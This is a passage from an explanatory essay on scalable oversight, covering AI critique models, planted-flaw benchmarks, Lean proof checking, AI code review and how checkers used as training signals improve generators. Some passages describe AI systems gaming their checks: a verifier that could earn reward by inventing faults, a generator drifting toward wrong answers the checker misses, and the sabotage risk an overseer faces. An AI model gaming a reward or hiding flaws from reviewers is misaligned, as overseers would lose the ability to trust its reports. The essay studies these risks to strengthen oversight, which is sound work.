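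CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that listed more faults were more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false or petty one. McAleese and colleagues made this tradeoff adjustable. Their program writes 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of *r* + λ*n*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages criticised and λ is the bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique has 2 comments and a score of 1.0, and another has 5 comments and a score of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the program picks the short critique (1.2 to 0.9), and with λ at 0.3 it picks the long one (1.9 to 1.6). The researchers did not know which setting would be best for collecting training data.

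Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments and less often added any. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. The edited reviews contained more false or petty complaints than those of unassisted people but fewer than CriticGPT's, so the reviewers were useful mainly for removing bad comments.

In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of it not code. When CriticGPT raised a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% seems to apply only to answers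 it had criticized, and some raters may have been persuaded by a bad critique.

The study also has some bearing on whether fault-finding can be advanced separately. McAleese and colleagues trained models of several sizes and estimated that a model without critique training would need about 30 times as much computing power in its first stage of training to match CriticGPT at catching inserted bugs. This rough extrapolation suggests that developers can improve bug-finding a great deal without building a larger model. It does not show whether the same training also made CriticGPT a better programmer.

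### Research designs with planted flaws

Summaries and short programs are quite different from the work that alignment researchers need to check. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a proposed machine-learning experiment would support the claim it is meant to test.

Leading machine-learning conferences had picked the source papers for prominent presentation. A language model extracted the details of an experiment from each paper and wrote them up as a proposal, marking whatever the paper left out as unspecified. A model then planned a single methodological flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. The median proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text, or around 20 words. The most common type of flaw changed something else along with the method under test, so nobody could tell which had caused the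 result.

Other automated checks made sure that the edit would change the experiment in practice, that a reader could spot the flaw without the paper, and that the wording did not give away the altered version. After removing pairs that a group of models found easy, the researchers had 1,858 pairs from 981 papers. They asked each model which of the two designs was sounder, then asked again with the order reversed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in a single order and 25% of the time in both.

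Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 did about as well, but the researchers used Opus 5's answers for the questions it declined.

The order of the two designs mattered a great deal for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time in a single order but right in both orders only 43% of the time, so the order changed its choice for nearly half of the pairs (2 × (66 − 43) = 46%). When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how a model judges the sound one.

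Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers took the cases that Opus 4.6 got right in only one order and had another model compare Opus 4.6's reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. In 92% of them, the reasoning had identified the flaw. In the wrong answers they examined, models often named the relevant problem but gave it too little weight. One model excused an information leak because the flawed design disclosed it. Another objected when a design left failed cases out of its results, then praised the same choice when the order was reversed.

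Models did better on a set of hard pairs when told that one design contained a flaw and asked to find it, and better still when told the type of flaw. They also did better when given separate reviews of each design, with no hint that anyone had altered either. Overseers would not normally know whether a flaw was present, but they could still ask a model to look for defects rather than give an overall opinion.

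Ebadian and colleagues call their accuracies optimistic estimates of how reliable models would be in real scientific oversight. Each altered proposal contains one added flaw and is shown beside a nearly identical sound version, which focuses the comparison. Real proposals can have several weaknesses that interact, and some design choices can be settled only by running the experiments. Overseers also usually lack a sound version for comparison. When models rated each design alone on a scale from 0 to 100, Opus 5 was still the best, but it rated the sound design higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

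However, the benchmark makes the models look worse because the researchers deliberately removed the easier pairs and because some of the planted flaws are not really flaws. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate from those reviews that 86% of the benchmark is valid. Among the reviewed pairs that three strong models had all failed, only 66% were valid, so some of the apparent failures are probably reasonable disagreements with the benchmark.

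### Judging and generating can come apart

Ebadian and colleagues cite some studies in which recognising good work was easier than producing it and others in which it was harder.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) had one model write many solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, score them, then used the highest-scoring solution as the answer. This works only if the verifier can recognise correct solutions that the generator finds some of the time but cannot produce reliably. The verifier learned to score solutions from whether they reached the right final answer, so it doesn't give a person reasons to accept or reject them.

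Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar order for factual knowledge. Models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it unprompted, and the ability to confirm it survived further training better. But a model might also go on confirming an outdated answer. If a company changed its chief executive, for example, the model might accept both the old name and the new one. Such a model recognises more true statements than it can produce, but it also accepts false ones. Extra reasoning did not appear to close the gap.

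Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found little or no advantage for judging over producing answers. They asked models to write several answers to a question and then pick the best. To isolate the value of the choice, they compared the chosen answer with one drawn at random from the same set. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the models did not choose significantly better than chance. On trivia questions, Llama 2 7B did much worse than chance, scoring 20.2% with its own choices and 37.1% with random ones.

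Jiang and colleagues' evidence that models are no better at choosing among their own answers than at generating them is weaker than it seems. They made this claim the default hypothesis, so a comparison counted in its favour whenever the data could not rule it out. Llama 3 70B, for instance, chose slightly better than chance on all four tasks, but no single improvement was statistically significant. Choosing also cannot help when a model's answers are all right or all wrong.

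The studies also differ in whether the models were trained to judge. Saunders et al. and Cobbe et al. trained theirs on many examples, whereas Jiang et al. gave existing models instructions and a few examples. Judging may become a separate strength mainly when developers train for it, which would be mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to advance critique deliberately.

A critic can also help a model that is much better at producing answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems wrote critiques for one that solved 71.67%, and the stronger model's score rose to 75%. The gain is small, about two more correct answers, because the exams have only 60 problems over the two years.

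This evidence doesn't show that developers could improve judging without also improving research. Researchers constantly choose among possible experiments, so a model that gets better at picking the best of its own ten plans will do better research even if the plans themselves don't improve. Ebadian and colleagues also found that stronger models were generally better at spotting every type of flaw, but a comparison across models doesn't show whether training could improve one skill without the other.

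### Correct but useless critiques

Suppose a critic correctly reports that a proof fails because a bound in its third step is not uniform in *n*. A mathematician could check this, but most people could not. By the definition used here, the statement is a critique for the mathematician and only a verdict for people who cannot check it. They can rely on it only to the extent that the critic has been right before.

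Saunders and colleagues' measure deals sensibly with critiques that reviewers cannot follow. Reviewers have no basis for calling such a critique valid and serious, so it does little to raise the critiquing score, while the model's verdict still raises the judging score. The critique therefore adds to the gap between the two scores. Training may make such critiques rarer for the wrong reason. If raters reward only the critiques they understand, a critic may learn to report only the faults that are easy to explain.

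A critic that finds only trivial faults has the opposite problem, since everything it reports is easy to check. Suppose 100 research reports each contain one serious flaw. Critic A lists five small but real faults in every report and never mentions the serious one. Critic B finds the serious flaw in 40 reports and reports nothing else. Critic A produces 500 valid critiques and critic B produces 40, but only critic B helps anyone decide which reports to trust. Critic A may even do harm, because a reviewer who has worked through five real faults may think the report has been checked thoroughly.

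A similar problem could affect the 2022 study's results, where most of the extra faults that assisted reviewers found were minor, although they also found more major and critical ones. Counting planted flaws, as Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues did, guards against this because petty complaints don't add to the count. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), people critiqued a model's descriptions of videos and the model rewrote them. Training on the critiques worked well only if they were accurate, complete and constructive, meaning that they explained how to fix the fault as well as where it was.

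### What an overseer gains from critiques now

Critiques help most when the fault is in one place and the overseer can recognise it once someone points it out. Bugs in short programs and omissions from a summary are like this. McAleese and colleagues caution that many real bugs span many lines, a case they did not study. OpenAI adds that some work may be too complex for even an expert with a model's help to evaluate.

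People are also less reliable as filters than the CriticGPT results might suggest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give such judges useful help. A critique can also make its readers' opinions more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who had read the same detailed AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few people, the closer agreement may be chance. It could also mean that the critique was informative, or that everybody overlooked whatever it left out. Reviewers could guard against this by writing down their own view before reading the critique.

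Overseers can also use a model's inconsistency to decide which of its answers to check. Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in both orders for 43% of the *Tampered ML* pairs, and its results imply that it chose the flawed one in both orders for about 11%. Its consistent choices were therefore right about four times in five, compared with two times in three for a single showing. An overseer who asked twice could accept the consistent answers with more confidence and send the other 46% of pairs to a person. Asking twice takes little extra compute, but it does not catch flaws that the model misjudges both times.

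Ebadian and colleagues did not give the models' reviews to people, so it is unclear how much a current model would help a human reviewer of research designs. Their own human reviewers, who did not yet know which design had the planted flaw, preferred the original in 59% of the 210 pairs. The sample contained disproportionately many difficult pairs, so this is not a fair measure of human ability, but it suggests that many reviewers would struggle to tell a model's good objections from its bad ones.

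## Verifying proofs and code

When reviewing mathematical proofs and some computer programs, people can leave part of the judgement to a simple program whose result isn't affected by persuasive writing. They still have to decide what that program should check.

### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Factoring 8,051 by hand means trying prime numbers in order until the 23rd, 83, divides it evenly. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. Proofs are also easier to check than to find. If a proof has 10 steps and a mathematician could plausibly try 20 moves at each one, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences. Someone looking for the proof may try many that fail, but someone checking it follows only one.

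How much effort checking saves depends on what the checker has to establish. One input that crashes a program proves that the program is faulty, however long the input took to find. Correctness is harder to establish, because the program must work on every input and a reviewer who finds no bug may have missed one. A proof of correctness covers every input, but someone has to check the proof. Mathematicians normally leave out steps that experts consider routine, so checking a proof can take a specialist a long time. OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

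### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean, the one OpenAI uses, has a small central program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a proof of a statement only if each step follows from the rules of logic, a few basic axioms, and definitions and theorems it has already accepted.

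For example, the formal version of "the sum of two even numbers is even" is, in words, that for any whole numbers *m* and *n*, if *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*, then *m* + *n* = 2*c* for some whole number *c*. The proof has to supply *c*. If *c* is *a* + *b*, the proof must show that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which it can do by citing the distributive law from Lean's library. If *c* is *a* × *b*, the proof must show that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*ab*. This is false when *a* and *b* are both 1, so no valid steps can establish it and the kernel rejects the proof.

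The kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so people can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. They still have to check that the proof has no added axioms or gaps. Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry", which reviewers can search for. Quartz (2026) reported that the word did not appear in ten proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026.

AI systems have become much better at writing such proofs. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) presented a model that wrote Lean proofs for high-school competition problems. Axiom Prover, the leading system on a public leaderboard of hard formalization problems run by Lean, has solved 264 of them.

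### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks only the formal proof. Someone also has to translate the informal claim into a formal statement, and someone has to judge whether that statement captures what people want.

A bad translation can make a theorem easier to prove. If the translator of the even-number claim forgot the 2 in the conclusion, the theorem would be only that some whole number *c* equals *m* + *n*, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because there are no such primes.

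Programs have the same problem. Suppose a company wants a function that sorts a list, with a proof that it works. The specification, the formal statement of what the function must do, might require only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Adding that the output must contain the same items helps, but the wording matters:

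| Specification | Outputs it allows for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Many, including the empty list and 1, 1, 1 |
| It is also true that a value appears in the output if and only if it appears in the input | Several, including 1, 3 |
| It is also true that each value appears equally often in both | Only 1, 3, 3 |

If the numbers were customers' orders, a function proved correct against the middle specification could delete every repeat order. Even the last specification leaves things out. A function that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one would satisfy it, but would be far too slow, since a list of 20 different items has about 2.4 quintillion orderings. A program that sorts names by the computer's character codes can also have a flawless proof, but users will report a bug when it puts "Zoe" before "adam" because capital letters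 come first.

A model could help people find such mistakes by writing the most useless program it can that still satisfies the specification. The empty-list function is a good critique of the first specification because anyone can see what is wrong with the function. A second model could translate the formal statement back into English without seeing the original, so that people could compare the two. Developers might be able to improve these skills without making models much better at research. That seems less likely for proof-writing, since a model that writes proofs of new theorems is already doing mathematical research.

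Success in mathematics does not reliably predict success with software. Mathematicians have usually settled what a conjecture means before anyone proves it, whereas a software specification may have to cover memory, timing, hardware and unexpected inputs. Proofs about large commercial programs are rare. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* describes NOVA, a hypervisor (a program that keeps several operating systems apart on one machine), as one of the few industrial successes at scale its writer had heard of. The company BlueRock specified it and proved it correct. A fair test of AI-written verified software would score the code, the specification and the proof separately, because a model that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by requiring very little of the code.

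### What Lean settled about 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to publish the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof, which would be about 156 of the 372 families.

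For those 156, reviewers no longer have to look for gaps in the argument, but they must still compare each formal statement with the original problem, which is far less work than refereeing. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes OpenAI's August release of ten results, which took up 249 pages and all had Lean proofs. A reader who trusts Lean could check the main statements and the definitions they rely on, and skip most of those pages.

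The remaining 216 or so results depend on expert readers to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others and said an internal audit had found the problems. Errors like this are easy to overlook in prose, but Lean would reject a proof that depended on one, unless the mistake was in the statement itself.

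Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of the results, which have no Lean proofs.

Checking these manuscripts may also cost more than producing them, the reverse of the usual relation. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. A specialist who spends a week refereeing one probably costs more. If each failed problem took as much computing, the cost per success would be about 11 times higher, which would make the comparison less lopsided. Either way, OpenAI can buy more computing, but the number of specialists in a given area of number theory is limited.

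Some complaints about the release concerned relevance and clarity rather than correctness. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, of which one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The quality of the writing varied, and one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The advisory group asks companies for formal proofs wherever possible but holds that people still need to understand the arguments and check them together, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). Similarly, if a safety decision rests on a theorem, the people overseeing AI need to know both that the theorem is true and what it implies for the decision.

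### AI code review at OpenAI

Few programs have a formal specification, so software teams rely mainly on tests and code review. In a code review, a colleague reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before the team adds it to the main program. At some companies, AI systems now do much of this reading.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. Earlier tools usually showed a model only the changed lines, but this reviewer can also read the whole codebase and run programs. In tests on open-source projects, both abilities helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

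The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. If *p* is the probability that a comment is correct, the value of making it is

*p* × (cost the fix saves) − (cost of checking the comment) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment is worth making when *p*, the probability that it is right, is above about 19% if the bug would waste two hours, or above about 71% if it would waste 20 minutes. For an overseer looking for sabotage, a missed flaw would do much more harm than lost hours, so the overseer would want a reviewer that comments on slight suspicion. OpenAI's default settings are therefore a poor guide to what the same model could catch if developers set it up for that purpose. Users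 can change the balance through their instructions.

The reviewer examines every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Inside the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code. These figures suggest that about half of the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Estimating that would require planted bugs or a much slower second review.

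Trębacz and colleagues also tested whether checking takes less computing than producing. They varied how much computing the reviewer could use to find problems that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code. With a small fraction of the computing the generator had used, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems, and extra computing mostly reduced false alarms. But limiting the reviewer's computing hurt its performance more on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test also included only bugs that someone had already found, which are probably the easier ones.

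The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so Trębacz and colleagues expect both abilities to improve together. That would make code review hard to advance separately. The writer and reviewer may also share blind spots. To check for this, they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in code from Codex and in code from people, and so far they consider the rates similar. But a bug that both writer and reviewer miss produces no comment, so it would not affect these rates. The researchers also report that fewer merged changes need later bug fixes, which is better evidence, although they give no figure. They warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

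### What happened to human review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The study estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed.

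Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al.'s main estimate of the gain from AI is smaller, about 1.46 times, because it excludes company-wide changes. Developers chose when to start using AI, so even this estimate could partly reflect who was keenest to use it.

Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the company filled the gap mostly with automated review:

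| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew, to about 310 for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number that got a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

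He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. These are weak signals, because somebody has to notice a defect before reversing a change. They also miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The study did not measure how many flaws either kind of reviewer caught. The company may have replaced people with something just as good, or it may have stopped checking code whose problems have not yet surfaced.

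### How much of alignment research can be stated formally

Some researchers want formal guarantees for AI systems themselves. Their approach, often called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the system's actions meet the specification within that model. Its proponents can point to Lean, where an untrusted system does the difficult search for a proof and a small trusted program checks the result. They also expect that proofs will take much less work to write with AI. If the effort of writing proofs kept formal methods out of most software, NOVA may become less of an exception.

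Proofs can be useful without covering a model's weights. Developers could require proofs about what a model produces, such as code that controls which files an AI agent may open. A person can read the statement "The agent never writes outside this folder," and a machine can check it, at least against a description of the operating system. Proofs about the underlying hardware are harder, and the guarantee fails if the real chip behaves differently from its description.

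Sceptics object that the most important properties have no formal statement. Nobody has written a formal definition of deceiving a user that covers all the ways of doing it. A narrower property, such as never printing a particular password, is easy to state but hard to prove for a large model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, too many to check one at a time, and a shorter proof would have to rely on some structure in the weights that people understand. A specification of harm to people would also need a model of how people react, and a proof based on a wrong model could be more dangerous than no proof, because people would trust it.

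The sceptics seem right about most current alignment research, which is experimental. A claim such as "this training method makes models more honest" depends on the experimental results and the quality of the measurements. A proof assistant could confirm that the analysis code computes an average correctly, but it would not detect that the researchers had changed two things at once, because the code can be correct even when the experiment is flawed. Changing two things at once was the most common planted flaw in the *Tampered ML* research designs.

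Less strict formal methods might apply to more questions. *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training an assistant to turn a question in ordinary language into a small program that models the situation, which a person could then run and examine. Unlike a Lean proof, the program would not guarantee that the answer is right, but an overseer could change one of the assistant's assumptions and see whether the answer changed. As with the sorting specification, the overseer would still have to judge whether the program resembled the real situation, but here no kernel would check the rest.

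## Why a better checker tends to produce a better generator

When a program can check a proof, people can accept the proof from an AI system they don't trust. The same check lets a developer get better results from the system by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping whatever passes. This second use is the main objection to treating critique and verification as purely protective skills. A good checker makes a developer's system better at the task itself, because the developer can use it to choose among the generator's attempts, tell the generator what to revise, or score its answers in reinforcement learning.

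### Choosing among many attempts

Suppose a generator gets 20% of its answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If a better checker still accepts 90% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones, 4 wrong answers get through instead of 8, and the share rises to 82%. The generator is no better than before, but someone who sees only the accepted answers gets a right one about four times as often as someone who sees them all.

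In general, if the generator is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, the share of accepted answers that are right is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Most of the room for improvement is in *f*. A checker that accepted every right answer and 10% of wrong ones would raise the figure only from 69% to 71%. On harder problems, *f* has to be much smaller:

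| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right, if the generator is right 20% of the time | The same, if the generator is right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 8% |
| 5% | 82% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 90% |

In the bottom right case, the developer needs about 100 attempts for each accepted answer. A good enough checker therefore lets a developer make up for a weak generator by spending more on computing.

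*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured this effect in AI agents that fix software bugs. The researchers trained a model both to write fixes and to choose among candidate fixes, then used the trained model in one role at a time. With the original model in both roles, the agents resolved 31.9% of the problems. Using the trained model only to choose fixes raised this to 36.5%, and using it only to write them raised it to 38.5%. Better checking raised the success rate about two-thirds as much as better writing did.

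The trained checker was much weaker on unfamiliar errors. It rejected 91% of wrong repairs of the kinds it had seen in training, but only 74% of wrong repairs that other systems had produced in their normal work. That drop would cut the share of accepted answers that are right from 71% to 46% for the generator that is right 20% of the time, with 90% of right answers still accepted. Overseers who rely on a checker face the same drop when they meet a kind of error its training did not cover.

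### Checkers as training signals

Using a checker to choose among a generator's attempts takes extra computing every time. Training the generator with reinforcement learning on the checker's scores can make the gain permanent, because the generator then gets more answers right on the first try.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives a simple demonstration using a model trained repeatedly on its own solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and then tested on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The model's score rose from 45.5% to 51.2% when the researchers kept only solutions that passed checks on the arithmetic, intermediate steps and final answer. It rose to around 47% when they checked only the final answers, and fell to 41.4% when they checked nothing. The full set of checks was fairly mechanical and rejected about a third of the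 solutions that had reached the right answer.

A checker's mistakes matter more in training, because the generator learns from them. In the example, 31% of the answers the first checker rewards are wrong. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that a verifier that accepted too many wrong answers added considerable noise to the generator's training. The generator may also drift towards the kinds of wrong answer the checker misses. Suppose this raised the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts from 10% to 50%, while the generator was still right 20% of the time. Then 40 of every 58 accepted answers, or 69%, would be wrong. Training a generator against a checker can therefore make the checker less useful to overseers.

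In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a system around this kind of training. They had mathematicians score a model's proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to describe each proof's faults and predict its score. Such a verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults, so they trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real. Adding its judgement to the reward left the accuracy of the scores unchanged but raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, which is the sort of improvement human overseers would want.

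They then used the verifier to train a generator, which started from the verifier's weights. The generator had to write a proof and assess it, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for the assessment. For a proof that scored zero, it could get up to 0.24 by reporting the faults and nothing by claiming the proof was sound. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to check and supplied new training data for the verifier. In the last two rounds, models labelled this data without human help.

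On the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best ones using the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Even if each check had only a 1% chance of wrongly faulting a sound proof, only about half of sound proofs would pass all 64. According to the mathematicians who marked the results, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the checker contributed.

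Training a model to judge answers can make it better at solving problems, even without rewards for solving them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some small Qwen models with rewards for solving mathematics problems, and others with rewards only for correctly judging whether their own solutions were right. The solving scores below are averages over six sets of mathematics problems, and the judging scores measure how well the models judged a different model's solutions.

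| Weights in the model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only as judges solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Training to solve did not reliably improve judging, although it did for the largest model. In these experiments, practice at checking also improved solving, which is a problem for anyone hoping to improve checking alone. But the models were small, the problems all had known answers, and the same model played both roles.

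### Critiques that guide revisions

A critic can also raise a generator's scores without any change to the generator's weights. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model answer a question, then revise its answer using a critique from a second model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a generator with 7 billion weights scored 45.74% alone and 58.40% with their best critic. It scored 51.84% with a critic that had only learned to imitate example critiques, so reinforcement learning on the critic accounts for about half of the gain.

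The researchers' early attempts show why good critics are hard to train. When they rewarded the critic only for right answers after revision, it became too cautious and left many wrong answers unchanged. When they gave extra reward for corrections, the critic led the generator to abandon right answers. They solved this by first rewarding accurate verdicts and only later adding a reward for useful revisions.

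Critics weaker than the generator can help too. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* reports a test of a critic with 3.8 billion parameters and a generator with 14 billion on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. The critic raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 50.51% to 51.99%, or about three questions. With 16 attempts per question, it raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 83.84% to 90.40%.

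The result for 16 attempts is hard to interpret. The questions have four options each, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer about 99% of the time. Critiques may raise the score just by making the generator change its answer more often. The developer would also need a checker to tell which of the 16 attempts was right.

Poor critiques reduced the benefit. For each question, the researchers looked for a critique that had led the generator to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and reused it on every attempt. With four attempts, the generator found the right answer on 68.18% of questions, compared with 74.75% without critiques. With 16 attempts, it found the right answer on 83.33%, about the same as without critiques. But on a test of following instructions, even the worst critiques were better than none.

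*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, August 2026) reports evidence that better critiques do not always help a weaker generator much. Small Qwen models received critiques of their writing, first from a critic with 8 billion weights and then from one with 32 billion. A judge model rated the larger critic's critiques higher, but generators with 4 and 8 billion weights followed them less closely. Their revisions were still better with the larger critic, but by less than 0.1 points out of 10.

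For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested separate changes, such as adding a former rival, and the generator made most of them. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, but the generator made only isolated changes. The larger critic's critique was rated higher than the smaller critic's (9.00 versus 8.33), but the generator scored lower on following it (3.50 versus 8.75).

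Kim and colleagues then trained a critic with 8 billion weights to write critiques that one particular generator could use. It improved the generator's writing by 2.78 points out of 100, compared with 1.49 for a critic with 120 billion weights that lacked this training. Revising without a critique gained 0.97 points, so the large critic added only about half a point. This weakens the objection for small generators, but larger ones followed the same critiques much more closely and improved more. A developer with a strong generator could probably use most of a strong critic's advice.

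### Which tasks AI systems learn

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalised from cases like these in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He claimed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He calls a task easy to verify if everyone agrees on what a good solution is and if checks take seconds, can run many at a time, closely track quality, and can rank solutions by how good they are. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones of a fixed size. A program can score each attempt, and Google's AlphaEvolve system improves such solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes.

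Wei argues from examples and does not measure the relation. His main evidence is that AI systems have solved most benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. As he notes, though, benchmarks that are hard to verify are unlikely to become popular, so few cases could count against him. The experiments above provide good support for the weaker claim that a task is easier to train on when it has a check that is accurate and easy to run.

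He adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or tests in advance. If he is right, building a checker for some kind of research also makes it easier to train AI to do that research. A good checker for alignment research would therefore speed up alignment research, but a checker for research in general would also speed up work on more capable AI.

### Proposals for keeping the benefit with overseers

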